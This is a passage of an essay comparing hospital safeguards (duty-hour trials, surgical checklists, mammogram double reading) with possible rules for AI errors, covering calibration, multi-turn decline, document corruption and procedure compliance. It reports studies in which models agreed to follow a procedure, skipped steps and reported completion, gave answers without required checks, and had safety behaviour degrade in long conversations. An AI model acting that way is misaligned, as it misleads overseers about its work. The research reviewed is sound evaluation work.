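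FIRST, published in 2016, randomly assigned 117 American surgical training programmes either to the usual duty-hour rules or to flexible ones that dropped the limits on shift length and the required time off between shifts. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1% died or had a serious complication under the flexible rules and 9.0% under the usual ones. Residents under the usual rules were more likely to report having left during an operation (13.2% against 7.0%) and having handed over a patient with an active problem (46.3% against 32.0%).

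iCOMPARE, whose patient results appeared in 2019, did much the same with 63 programmes in internal medicine. Thirty-day mortality went from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. The flexible programmes therefore did about 0.4 percentage points worse, a difference that could easily be chance.

Both were non-inferiority trials, which test whether one option is worse than another by more than a margin chosen in advance. In iCOMPARE the margin was one percentage point. The data were compatible with flexible rules being worse by up to 0.93 points, so flexible rules counted as no worse.

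Christopher Landrigan and Charles Czeisler, who had both worked on the Boston trial, objected in a letter that iCOMPARE had too little statistical power and could easily miss a real difference. The trial's margin allowed deaths to rise by one percentage point, which means 8% more deaths when about 12.5% of patients die anyway. Hopkins, in *iCOMPARE, what value does it add to resident duty-hour discussions?*, puts this at 2,646 additional deaths, or nearly 80,000 a year if extended to the whole country. Nobody has shown that these deaths occurred, but a trial whose margin allows for them can't establish that long shifts are safe.

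Hopkins's second objection is that an intern's order passes through more senior doctors, pharmacists and nurses before it reaches the patient, and any of them may stop a mistake. Deaths within 30 days are therefore a poor measure of how many errors interns make. They are closer to a measure of the rate of fatal errors that nobody caught.

The two groups also differed little in how tired they were. Both kept the 80-hour weekly limit. According to JournalFeed's *Resident Schedule Perfection?*, interns in iCOMPARE slept an average of 7.03 hours under the standard rules and 6.85 under the flexible ones, a difference of 11 minutes. The trial is decent evidence that this particular cap on shifts made little difference to mortality, but it provides almost no evidence about whether fatigue harms patients.

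### Shorter shifts without an extra doctor

ROSTERS, published in 2020, returned to counting errors. In six American children's intensive-care units, residents worked shifts of 24 hours or more for eight months and shifts of at most 16 hours for another eight, in random order. Observers followed them for 72,102 hours. Several of the researchers had run the Boston trial and expected to confirm its findings.

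The shorter shifts reduced fatigue. Residents slept almost four hours more a week, and the share of days on which they got less than four hours of sleep fell from 25% to 9%. They also did better on tests of alertness, but they made serious errors more often.

| | Landrigan and colleagues, Boston | ROSTERS |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Two for adults, in one hospital | Six for children, across the United States |
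| Staffing on shorter shifts | Four interns instead of three | Each hospital made its own arrangements |
| Patients per trainee doctor | Kept roughly constant | Rose from 6.7 to 8.8 |
| Serious errors by trainees per 1,000 patient-days | Fell from 136.0 to 100.1 | Rose from 79.0 to 97.1 |

The raw error rates in ROSTERS differ by 23%. After allowing for differences between hospitals and between periods, the researchers estimated the increase at 53%. Errors rose at three hospitals, stayed about the same at two, and fell by three quarters at one.

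Workload is the most likely explanation. If each doctor works fewer hours and nobody hires another doctor, those on duty have more patients each. Only the three hospitals where residents already had the most patients got worse, and the hospital that improved was the one where they had the fewest. Handovers also became more frequent, but this happened at all six hospitals, including the one that improved.

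The researchers tried to separate the two effects by adjusting for the number of patients per doctor. When they used the exact numbers, the result reversed, and shorter shifts came with 46% fewer errors. When they sorted the workloads into four groups instead, the reduction was 26%, and with three groups, shorter shifts came with 32% more errors. The result isn't reliable, because its direction depends on the grouping. The trial had only twelve workload figures, one for each hospital on each schedule, and workload tended to rise when shifts got shorter, so there was little data to separate their effects. The researchers rightly called the finding exploratory.

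Even so, ROSTERS is hard to reconcile with the simple reasoning behind duty-hour limits. The rule targeted a real failure mode and reduced it, but errors still went up, probably because the rule made a different failure mode worse.

*The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reviews 108 studies, only eight of them randomised. In the pooled mortality studies, the odds of death were about 11% lower with shorter shifts, and 16% lower where the limit was 16 hours or less. The randomised trials showed no such benefit. The benefit for non-surgical patients also disappeared when the review excluded studies that ran for more than five years, which suggests that it came from general improvements in medicine over time. Daitch and colleagues rated 95% of the non-randomised studies, and seven of the eight trials, as having a high risk of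 bias.

The doctors themselves seem to have gained more. In one study in the review, first-year residents had 24% fewer car crashes and over 40% fewer injuries from needles and other sharp instruments after the 16-hour limit began in 2011. The evidence is therefore somewhat stronger for Europe's reason for limiting hours, workers' well-being, than for America's.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

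The surgical checklist became famous through a 2009 study of eight hospitals in eight countries. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) gives the main results. Among 3,733 patients who had operations before the hospitals introduced the checklist, 11.0% had complications and 1.5% died. Among 3,955 who had operations afterwards, 7.0% had complications and 0.8% died, so the death rate fell by almost half.

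The results behind the average differ widely by country. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reports statistically significant improvements only in Jordan, the Philippines and England. In the Philippine hospital, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, mostly because far fewer wounds became infected. The hospitals in the United States, Canada, New Zealand, India and Tanzania showed no significant change.

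Ontario's hospitals then adopted surgical checklists, which allowed a much larger test. A 2014 study of 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations compared the three months before adoption with the three months after. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. A small benefit is still possible, but if deaths had fallen as steeply as in the eight hospitals, Ontario's rate would have dropped to about 0.38%.

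De Jager and colleagues reviewed 25 studies, including both of these. Complications fell significantly in ten of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in four of 18, none of them in a developed country, and rose in one. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) is much more favourable, reporting that mortality fell in 12 of the 13 studies it accepted. The two reviews disagree less than it seems, because Qaiser and colleagues count any fall, significant or not, including Ontario's.

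Meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, haven't settled the matter either. González Mariño examined three, and in all of them the checklist was associated with roughly a quarter fewer deaths. But each received the lowest rating, "critically low" confidence, on a standard scale for judging such work. Most of the underlying studies were not randomised, and combining them doesn't remove the biases they share.

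### How before-and-after studies mislead

Most of the evidence for checklists comes from comparing a hospital's results before and after it introduced one. These comparisons are cheap to run, but they can't separate the effect of the checklist from the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

Surgery keeps getting safer, which makes it harder to isolate a checklist's effect. Auckland City Hospital introduced the WHO checklist in November 2007, and patients operated on afterwards spent on average one more day alive and out of hospital during the 90 days after surgery. Qaiser and colleagues note that outcomes there had been improving since 2004 and kept improving until 2013, so some of that extra day would probably have come without the checklist.

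Hospitals also tend to introduce a checklist together with training. At a hospital in Connecticut, 23.6% of past patients had suffered complications or other adverse events. The rate was 15.9% after staff had team training but didn't use the checklist, and 8.2% when they used it as well. Half of the improvement therefore came before staff used the checklist. The 8.2% rate is also based on only 73 operations, so only about six patients had adverse events.

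Chance also affects results, especially when a hospital acts after an unusually bad spell. Its results will probably improve whatever it does, because bad spells end. A comparison group helps to expose this. In one British study, surgical teams took a one-day course in teamwork and then had coaching, and their complication rate rose from 21.5% to 26.8%. In a comparison group without the programme, it fell from 27.1% to 25.7%. The two groups started well apart and ended up close together, as one would expect if both rates were fluctuating around 26%, so the rise does not show that the training did harm.

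A better method is to plot results month by month and check whether the trend changes when the new rule starts. *Impact of physician shift work implementation on mortality and length of stay* applies this method to a Japanese emergency centre that moved its doctors to shift work in October 2023. It warns that seasonal effects and gradual changes in practice or in the mix of patients can still distort the result.

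A stepped-wedge trial deals with most of these problems. Every department eventually adopts the new practice, but in random order, so at any given moment some departments have it and others don't. A Norwegian trial of this kind, with 5,295 operations, found that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% with the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance. In India, a conventional randomised trial with 700 patients found 5.7% mortality with the checklist and 10% without it. These are two of the most carefully designed studies in de Jager and colleagues' review, and both favour the checklist. It probably helps, at least in hospitals that had been missing important steps and whose staff learned to use it properly. But the Norwegian hospitals also used lectures and written materials, so their improvement can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

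### Checklists on paper and in the operating room

Another possible explanation for Ontario's result is that many teams filled in the checklist without really using it. A hospital's records show that someone ticked the boxes, but not whether the surgeon stopped and listened or whether anyone looked at the patient's wristband before answering. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital that had reported full compliance with its checklist, and saw no team complete every item.

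Some checklist items are meant to prompt a specific action, such as giving antibiotics before the first cut. Others are meant to get people talking, so that a nurse who notices something wrong will say so. A team can tick a box about introductions without anyone becoming more willing to interrupt a surgeon. De Jager and colleagues, like González Mariño, warn that routine box-ticking may give staff a false sense of security, which could make the checklist worse than having none. González Mariño adds that the checklist increases the workload and that some staff see parts of it as another bureaucratic hurdle.

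In a British study of 6,714 patients, complications occurred in 11.2% of those whose teams completed the checklist and 16.9% of those whose teams didn't. This comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the checklist, because teams may be more likely to skip items in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger. Hospitals that use checklists faithfully may also be better run in other ways.

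Hospitals made the checklist standard before anyone had established how well it worked, and better trials may now never be run. González Mariño thinks it is no longer advisable to run randomised studies that would withhold the checklist from some patients, because so many countries have already adopted it.

### What a second radiologist adds

Double reading of mammograms is easier to evaluate. The clinic records what each reader decided, and follow-up tests show which recalled women had cancer, so researchers can work out what the second reader contributed without comparing different years or hospitals.

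Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2018) counted the cancers that only the second reader spotted among 805,206 women screened in England in a single year. There were 627, or 8.9% of the 7,055 cancers found. That is one extra cancer for about every 1,280 women whose images a second person read.

The effect on recalls depends on arbitration. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of the women. If the clinics had recalled every woman either reader picked out, the figure would have risen to 6.19%, or about 11,600 more women called back for tests, nearly all of them healthy. With arbitration of the disagreements, they recalled 4.08%. The full procedure found more cancers than the first reader alone and recalled fewer women. An earlier review of 17 studies by Taylor and Potts (2008) also found that double reading with arbitration detected more cancers and reduced recalls, while double reading in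 general increased recalls.

This is the strongest result for any of the three safeguards, but it has limits. The cancers that only the second reader saw were on average smaller and less aggressive, and more often at a very early stage that may never become dangerous, so finding them probably saves fewer lives than the 8.9% suggests. Arbitrators also cleared about 17,000 women whom at least one reader had wanted to recall, and a few of them may have had cancer. A first reader who knows that a colleague will check the same images may be less careful, which would make the second reader seem more useful than is really the case. The figures also can't show how many cancers both readers missed.

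Double reading also allowed an unusually clean test of a rule meant to counter fatigue. Radiologists read mammograms in batches, often of several dozen, and people generally become less vigilant during long, repetitive searches. If both readers go through a batch in the same order, they will be least alert for the same women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested an inexpensive remedy based on decades of research on attention. In 46 English screening centres, they had the second reader go through the batch in reverse. The trial included almost 1.2 million women, so even a small benefit should have been visible. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women when the orders differed and in 0.87% when they were the same, which is not a significant difference.

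### How leaky human safeguards change the comparison

These results weaken one part of the case for caution. Suppose colleagues catch only 52% of the oncologist's errors, as staff did with the interns' errors in Boston, instead of the 80% in the earlier example. An oncologist who makes 50 errors per 1,000 cases then leaves 24 uncaught. A machine whose errors nobody catches would now break even at 24 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 10, so one that makes 10 would do much better than the oncologist. The 52% comes from intensive care, so it is only a rough guide to oncology, but it was at least measured.

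In this calculation, the machine still leaves 10 errors per 1,000 uncaught and looks better only because the human alternative looks worse. The same colleagues would also check the machine's work. If they miss half of doctors' errors, which they have spent their careers learning to recognise, a hospital has little reason to expect them to do better with errors they have never seen.

A hospital may also be able to improve how well its staff perform. In the Boston trial, serious errors that staff did not catch fell by almost a third, from 65.7 to 45.1 per 1,000 patient-days, when the hospital added an intern and shortened shifts. Anyone comparing a new machine with an exhausted, understaffed ward should also ask what the ward could achieve with the same money spent on another doctor.

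Researchers have studied doctors' fatigue since 1971, yet more than thirty years after New York first limited doctors' working hours, they still disagree about whether such limits protect patients. That record is discouraging for anyone who thinks the gap in machine safeguards is temporary.

The first rule for AI in hospitals will most likely be that a doctor must check whatever the machine produces, and ROSTERS suggests how this could go wrong. If 50 discharge summaries a day each need five minutes of careful checking, the rule creates more than four hours of work. If the hospital doesn't schedule time for that work, doctors will either rush the checks or spend less time with patients, and in both cases the records will show that a doctor signed every summary.

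Hospitals could find out whether a safeguard for AI works before it becomes universal. Daitch and colleagues recommend stepped-wedge trials for future changes to doctors' hours, and the same design would suit an AI safeguard. Wards would adopt it one after another in random order, while someone counted the errors that reached patients and the hours staff spent checking. Most hospitals missed the chance to test surgical checklists this way. They still have the chance with AI, but only until checking by a doctor becomes so standard that no ethics committee would let a ward go without it.

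## Do machine errors follow patterns that a rule can use?

Designing a safeguard for AI requires some regularity in the errors it is meant to stop. Schneier and Sanders saw no such regularity in the language models of January 2025, whose errors seemed to them scattered across topics, confidently stated and inconsistent. Researchers have since measured all three properties, mostly in newer models.

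### Errors cluster by task

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 language models real documents from 52 kinds of work, including accounting ledgers, recipes and crystallography files. The models had to make a change and then undo it. In one task, a model split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference in content counts as damage.

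After 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models still returned Python code without loss. Most did far worse with ordinary prose and niche formats such as musical notation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 19, preserved at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Errors also become more common as a question requires more steps. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested flagship models from six companies as agents, programs that use tools to carry out a task. The agents answered 41 questions about invented financial documents. To decide whether a fund may buy more of a stock, for instance, an agent had to find the fund's rules as they stood on a certain date, the relevant clause, and the fund's current value in a separate report.

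Given only the relevant documents, all six models correctly answered every question that needed two linked look-ups. On questions that needed five, they were right 55% to 86% of the time. Adding irrelevant documents lowered overall accuracy by 4 to 18 percentage points. The five-look-up figures are rough because there were only seven such questions, each asked three times, but accuracy fell from two look-ups to five in all six models. A human analyst would probably find the same questions hardest.

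Errors in current models therefore appear to be unevenly distributed. A manager could reasonably spend more time checking answers that combine many documents and less checking edits to Python code. Spot checks would still be risky. Laban and colleagues describe the damage as sparse but severe, so someone who reads three pages out of thirty may miss it.

### What a model's confidence is worth

A simple rule would have a doctor check any case in which the machine reports less than 90% confidence. For this to work, the machine must be well calibrated, meaning that it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. It also needs discrimination, meaning that its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that reports 80% confidence for every answer, and gets 80% of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to check.

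To score the two together, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model gave an answer and a probability p that it was right. The penalty, known as the Brier score, is the average of

(p − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25% would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, at 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser.

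How far a model's confidence can be trusted depends on the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 points of its accuracy at telling real portraits from artificial ones. Most models tested a month earlier had been overconfident, by as much as 29 points. In Sánchez's quiz about charts, GPT-5.6 Sol reported 98% confidence on average and got 97% of the answers right. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models in ConfidenceBench, was just as confident and got only 84% right.

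*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which studies models that look for invented or contradictory content in text, supports the same conclusion. Among specialised models, the choice of test data explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, while the choice of model explained only 15%. Two general-purpose GPT-6 models were clearly more overconfident than the specialised ones.

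The study's figures also show how much checking a threshold might require. One specialised model, clef, was at least 90% confident in only a quarter of its decisions, and those decisions contained only 10% of its errors. A person who checked every decision below 90% confidence would therefore review three quarters of the decisions and see nine-tenths of the errors.

On some tasks, a model's confidence may be useless for predicting whether it is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a high confidence score was better evidence of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was right. A possible cause cited in the study is that rewarding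 a model for its answers during training tends to make it overconfident, while training it to imitate examples does not.

The longer trend is mixed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Calibration had improved noticeably. Discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A hospital could still use a confidence threshold, but only after testing the model on the kinds of cases it handles.

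### Asking again in the same or different words

The complaint about inconsistency has held up best. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36, and three score only 0.04. Even the newest models had modest average scores. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in word choice where the settings allowed it, so the remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's computers.

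Rewording an instruction also changed the results for many models, though the latest ones were somewhat better. Most models coped well when the researchers reordered the fields in a database's reply, changed the format of dates or made tools fail. A new employee, by contrast, would probably understand that "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" are the same request, but might get stuck when the database stopped responding.

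A rule can use a model's inconsistency to catch errors. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of runs, and its errors in different runs are independent. If a hospital asks three times, all three answers are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. The answers disagree in 48% of cases, which a doctor has to review. If instead the model always gets the same 20% of questions wrong, the three answers never disagree, so no doctor reviews them and 20% of the answers are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues' score also misses such repeated errors, since five failures out of five count as perfect consistency. A hospital can find out which case is closer to the truth by asking the model old questions with known answers several times each.

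### The nearest thing to fatigue

A language model doesn't get tired, so if each question arrives in a new conversation, it should answer the last one of the day as well as the first. Its answers can get worse within a single conversation, though, and Microsoft once responded with a restriction much like a duty-hour limit.

In February 2023, some early users of the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, reported strange or hostile replies in long chats. Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. It explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the model. After five turns, users had to clear the conversation and start again.

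Microsoft seems to have based the five-turn limit on users' habits rather than on research on errors. It said in its announcement that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit therefore placed little burden on users, a consideration that had also shaped the pilots' rest rules. Microsoft raised the limit to six turns within days and to 30 by that summer.

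A later systematic study, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Performance was on average 39% lower when the models received the details of a task bit by bit than when they received the same details in one message. The models could still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Their best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew sharply.

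This happens because the model processes the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, each time it responds. If the first message leaves something out, the model tends to guess and give a complete answer too soon. Later replies then build on the guess, and the model often fails to recover even when the user corrects it. Models also tend to miss information in the middle of a long text, which adds to the problem. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) cites experiments in which performance fell by up to 30% when the relevant information was in the middle.

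A model's own earlier replies may be part of the problem. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes an experiment with mathematical word problems in which performance partly recovered when the model's earlier replies were deleted and only the user's messages remained. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the decline to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and reports that a method for closing this gap reduced the decline significantly.

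Under either explanation, the number of turns only roughly predicts when errors become likely. These experiments mainly tested what happens when details arrive late, and a long conversation that began with a complete request may go better. A more precise rule than Microsoft's would be to start a new conversation once all the details are known and state the whole task in one message.

Better models and access to documents hadn't solved the problem by September 2026. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same decline in questions that require several linked facts, even when the model could retrieve relevant documents. The strongest retrieval method declined the most, and a highly capable model could lose its entire advantage over weaker ones.

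After a teenager's suicide led to a lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

OpenAI responded mainly by improving the model rather than capping conversation length. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced inadequate responses by 65% to 80%. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described updates meant to recognise risk that emerges gradually. A cap like Bing's could have cut off someone in distress mid-conversation. OpenAI did introduce reminders to take a break during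 long sessions, but these are for the user's benefit and don't clear the model's context.

### Damage that builds up in the work

Starting a new conversation doesn't repair errors that are already in a document. Laban and colleagues used a new session for every edit, and the documents still got steadily worse. The table gives the average score, out of 100, for how much of the original content survived.

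| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |

Newer models are much better over many edits. GPT-5.4 led GPT-5 by about 3 points after two edits and by 23 points after twenty. The GPT-6 models that followed probably do better still. Nobody checked the documents between edits, so these figures measure how fast damage accumulates without a safeguard.

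Short trials can hide differences between models. After two edits, GPT-5 scored 91.5 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 91.1. After twenty, GPT-5 scored 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1. A hospital that expects staff to update a document twenty times should test a model over twenty updates.

A sensible rule for discharge summaries would be to write each new draft from the patient's record instead of having the model edit yesterday's draft. Where editing is unavoidable, ordinary software can list every difference from the previous version, so that a reader is much less likely to miss a single deleted line.

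### Can a machine follow a checklist?

A model can have a whole checklist in its instructions and still skip a step, then report that it is complete.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared what models wrote with what they did. In the main experiment, six models from 2024 and 2025 had to check 50 files. They could open each file separately, as an auditor might require, or use a batch tool that processed them all at once, and a log recorded which tools they used. Under the default wording, none of the models opened files individually in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to open them individually but used the batch tool in all ten of its sessions.

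The result is less damning than it seems, because Shin gives the default wording as just "check these files". When the prompt explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six models opened 90% to 100% of the files individually, but Llama 3.3 70B opened only 10% and GPT-4o still opened none. With the default wording, a single correction during the session worked in all 30 sessions. Removing the batch tool raised the share of files opened individually from 0% to about 75%.

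Compliance also varied between tasks. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when the task required it. When they had to mask personal data before analysing a file, they did so only 4% of the time, even though no batch tool offered a shortcut. Shin's explanation is that training rewards text that people like. A written reason makes an answer look better, whereas masking data is extra work that the final text doesn't show.

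Shin also offers two proofs, that such a gap is inevitable under this kind of training and that nobody can detect it from text alone. The proofs assume much of what they conclude. The second, for example, treats whatever the text does not reveal about a model's behaviour as statistically independent of the text. It is also hard to call the gap inevitable if one correction can close it. The practical warning against relying on text alone is better supported. Nine people read the models' replies without seeing the logs, and their majority verdict did not correctly identify any of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. A doctor who reads "I checked all the notes" should want to see which notes the model opened.

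In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) found much better compliance in four newer models. They ran 15,475 trials on 13 business procedures, such as admitting patients and classifying dangerous goods. In some trials, the model received the whole procedure at the start. In others, a program gave the model one step at a time and waited for it to report a result before giving it the next.

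Depending on the model, models followed the procedure in 76% to 95% of trials when given all of it in their instructions, and in 95% to 99% when given one step at a time. This standard was lenient, because a model only had to use at least half of the expected tools, in any order. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, giving one step at a time worked slightly worse than giving the full procedure for two of the stronger models.

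The benefit of releasing instructions one step at a time was clearest in a procedure for vetting business customers. When the models had the full instructions, they produced 31% to 49% of their correct answers without carrying out the required checks. An accuracy test would have counted these answers as successes. When the models received one step at a time, the share fell to between 0% and 8%.

The method costs two to three times as much to run, and it works badly for some branching procedures, where the right step depends on what comes later. On video classification, the share of trials in which the model both followed the procedure and got the right answer fell by about 22 percentage points. The method also makes a model repeat any mistake in the procedure. In a preliminary test, the customer-service instructions put the check for whether to escalate a complaint before the check for whether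 it was already resolved, so models gave wrong answers. The log showed which steps had failed, and an AI tool reordered them within a minute. Because the model sees only one line at a time, it has little chance to notice such a fault and object, as a pilot reading a faulty checklist might.

### Lists of agent failures

Designers also need to know which steps agents tend to get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues built their list from the top down, starting with how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and industrial process control judge reliability. They settled on four recurring questions:

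- Does the system behave the same way each time?
- Does it cope when conditions change?
- Can it tell when it is likely to fail?
- How bad are the failures?

They turned these into twelve measures. For customer-service tasks, they also defined four types of violation: making unauthorised changes, getting amounts wrong, failing to verify a customer's identity, and giving in to attempts to get round company policy. A language model checked the full record of each task for these violations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common type across all the models. The newest models had far fewer violations overall.

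*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a program that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the record of the agent's work against them. In 424 records from telecom, retail and airline customer service, AgentPex found violations that a check of the final result had missed. For example, an agent may give a customer the right refund without confirming the customer's identity.

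A fixed list makes models easy to compare, but it omits anything its designers didn't think of. AgentPex adapts to each agent, but it can find only violations of rules that somebody wrote down. Both methods rely on AI to do the checking, which adds errors of its own. Neither explains why a failure happened, whereas the eye-tracking study of radiologists began to explain why they missed nodules. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because an agent that charges the wrong amount after misreading the price needs a different safeguard from one that read the price correctly but made an arithmetic mistake.

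### Which patterns are stable enough for a rule

A pattern is useful for a rule if it appears in many models and staff can recognise it without knowing the right answer. The number of linked documents, the number of edits and the log of completed steps meet both conditions reasonably well. Staff can easily see a model's confidence, but its meaning varies too much between tasks to support a general rule.

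| Pattern | Possible rule | Evidence that the rule works |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls as a question needs more linked documents | A person checks answers that combine four or more | No trial; Sánchez found the pattern in six models |
| Damage depends on the type of document | Use a model only for types on which it has passed a long test | No trial; Laban and colleagues found large differences between 52 fields |
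| Errors sometimes come with lower confidence | A person checks answers below a threshold set on local cases | Mixed; for clef, it would catch 90% of errors at the cost of checking 75% of decisions |
| Answers vary between runs | Ask several times and refer disagreements to a person | Rabanser and colleagues measured the variation, not this remedy; it can't catch errors that recur every time |
| Performance falls when details arrive over several turns | Start again with the whole task in one message | Good in simulations, where models did much better with complete instructions |
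| Damage builds up over repeated edits | Return to the source, or compare every version with the last | No trial |
| Models skip steps and report success | Release one step at a time and check the log | The largest test, by Schabert and Peters; compliance rose, but some branching procedures suffered |

The rule in the last row made models follow procedures more often, but the three stronger models gave slightly fewer correct answers overall. Similarly, residents in the ROSTERS trial slept more under duty-hour limits but made more serious errors. A hospital that gives a model its procedures one step at a time should therefore count wrong letters as well as skipped steps.

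## Do two readers fail on the same cases?

A machine that makes errors people don't expect is hard to supervise, but it might also be a good second reader, because its errors differ from theirs. If a tired radiologist overlooks a faint patch, an equally tired colleague may overlook it too, whereas a machine doesn't get tired.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* applies the argument to laboratory safety. The developers of a test called LabSafety Bench had judged current models unsafe for work such as designing experiments, because none identified more than 70% of hazards. The paper argues that a tool that notices two-thirds of hazards is useless only if the person working with it notices none. It multiplies their miss rates to estimate how often both would miss the same hazard. The last column below, which is not in the paper, gives the lowest and highest joint miss rates possible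 with the same individual rates.

| | Person notices | AI notices | Both miss, by multiplication | Both miss, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested person, weaker AI | 80% | 60% | 8% | 0% to 20% |
| Rested person, average AI | 80% | 70% | 6% | 0% to 20% |
| Tired person on a night shift | 50% | 70% | 15% | 0% to 30% |

Multiplying is correct only if the errors are independent. If the AI in the first row missed everything the person misses, the figure would stay at 20%. The improvement in the third row is more certain because the AI notices more than the tired person does. Even with the greatest possible overlap in their errors, the share of missed hazards falls from 50% to 30%, provided the person acts on the warnings.

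The paper acknowledges that overlapping errors are the most dangerous case, but it assumes that the errors of an AI that only gives advice are "largely uncorrelated with human attentional failures" and offers no measurement of this. Even if that is true of lapses in attention, people also miss hazards that are hard to recognise, and those may be hard for a machine to recognise too.

### The chance that both readers miss

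Suppose two readers examine the same mammograms without consulting each other. For one particular cancer, let a be the chance that the first reader misses it and b the chance that the second does. Because they work separately, the chance that both miss this cancer is a × b. Some cancers are harder to see than others, so a and b vary from case to case, and the overall chance of a joint miss is the average of a × b. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so:

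chance that both miss = (first reader's miss rate × second reader's miss rate) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if the same cancers tend to be hard for both readers. It is negative if the second reader tends to do better on the cancers that the first finds harder, and zero if there is no tendency either way.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, apply this formula to software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They point out that a program could be very useful if it were especially good at finding the cancers that are hardest for readers to spot, even if it did much worse on most others. But the program only helps readers notice suspicious areas, so a cancer it marks still goes undetected if the reader judges the area harmless.

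There is a good reason to expect a positive covariance. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority's answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate work is not enough to make the failures independent. For any given input, let θ be the share of programmers whose version would fail on it. Two versions picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ × θ. Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

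chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, the versions fail together more often than the product of their failure rates would imply, even if the programmers never communicate.

Suppose two radiologists read scans of 100 cancers. Each misses 10% of the 80 easy cancers and 60% of the 20 hard ones, or 8 + 12 = 20 in total. If their errors were independent across all 100 cancers, they would both miss the same 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. If their errors are independent only among cancers of the same difficulty, they both miss 80 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8 of the easy cancers and 20 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 7.2 of the hard ones, or 8 in total. The differences in difficulty double the number of cancers that both radiologists miss.

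Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same pool of programmers. A machine doesn't come from the same pool as radiologists, and different cancers may be hard for it to detect. The table compares three possible second readers, each missing 20 cancers in 100.

| Second reader | Easy cancers missed | Hard cancers missed | Missed by both readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 8 | 12 | 8 |
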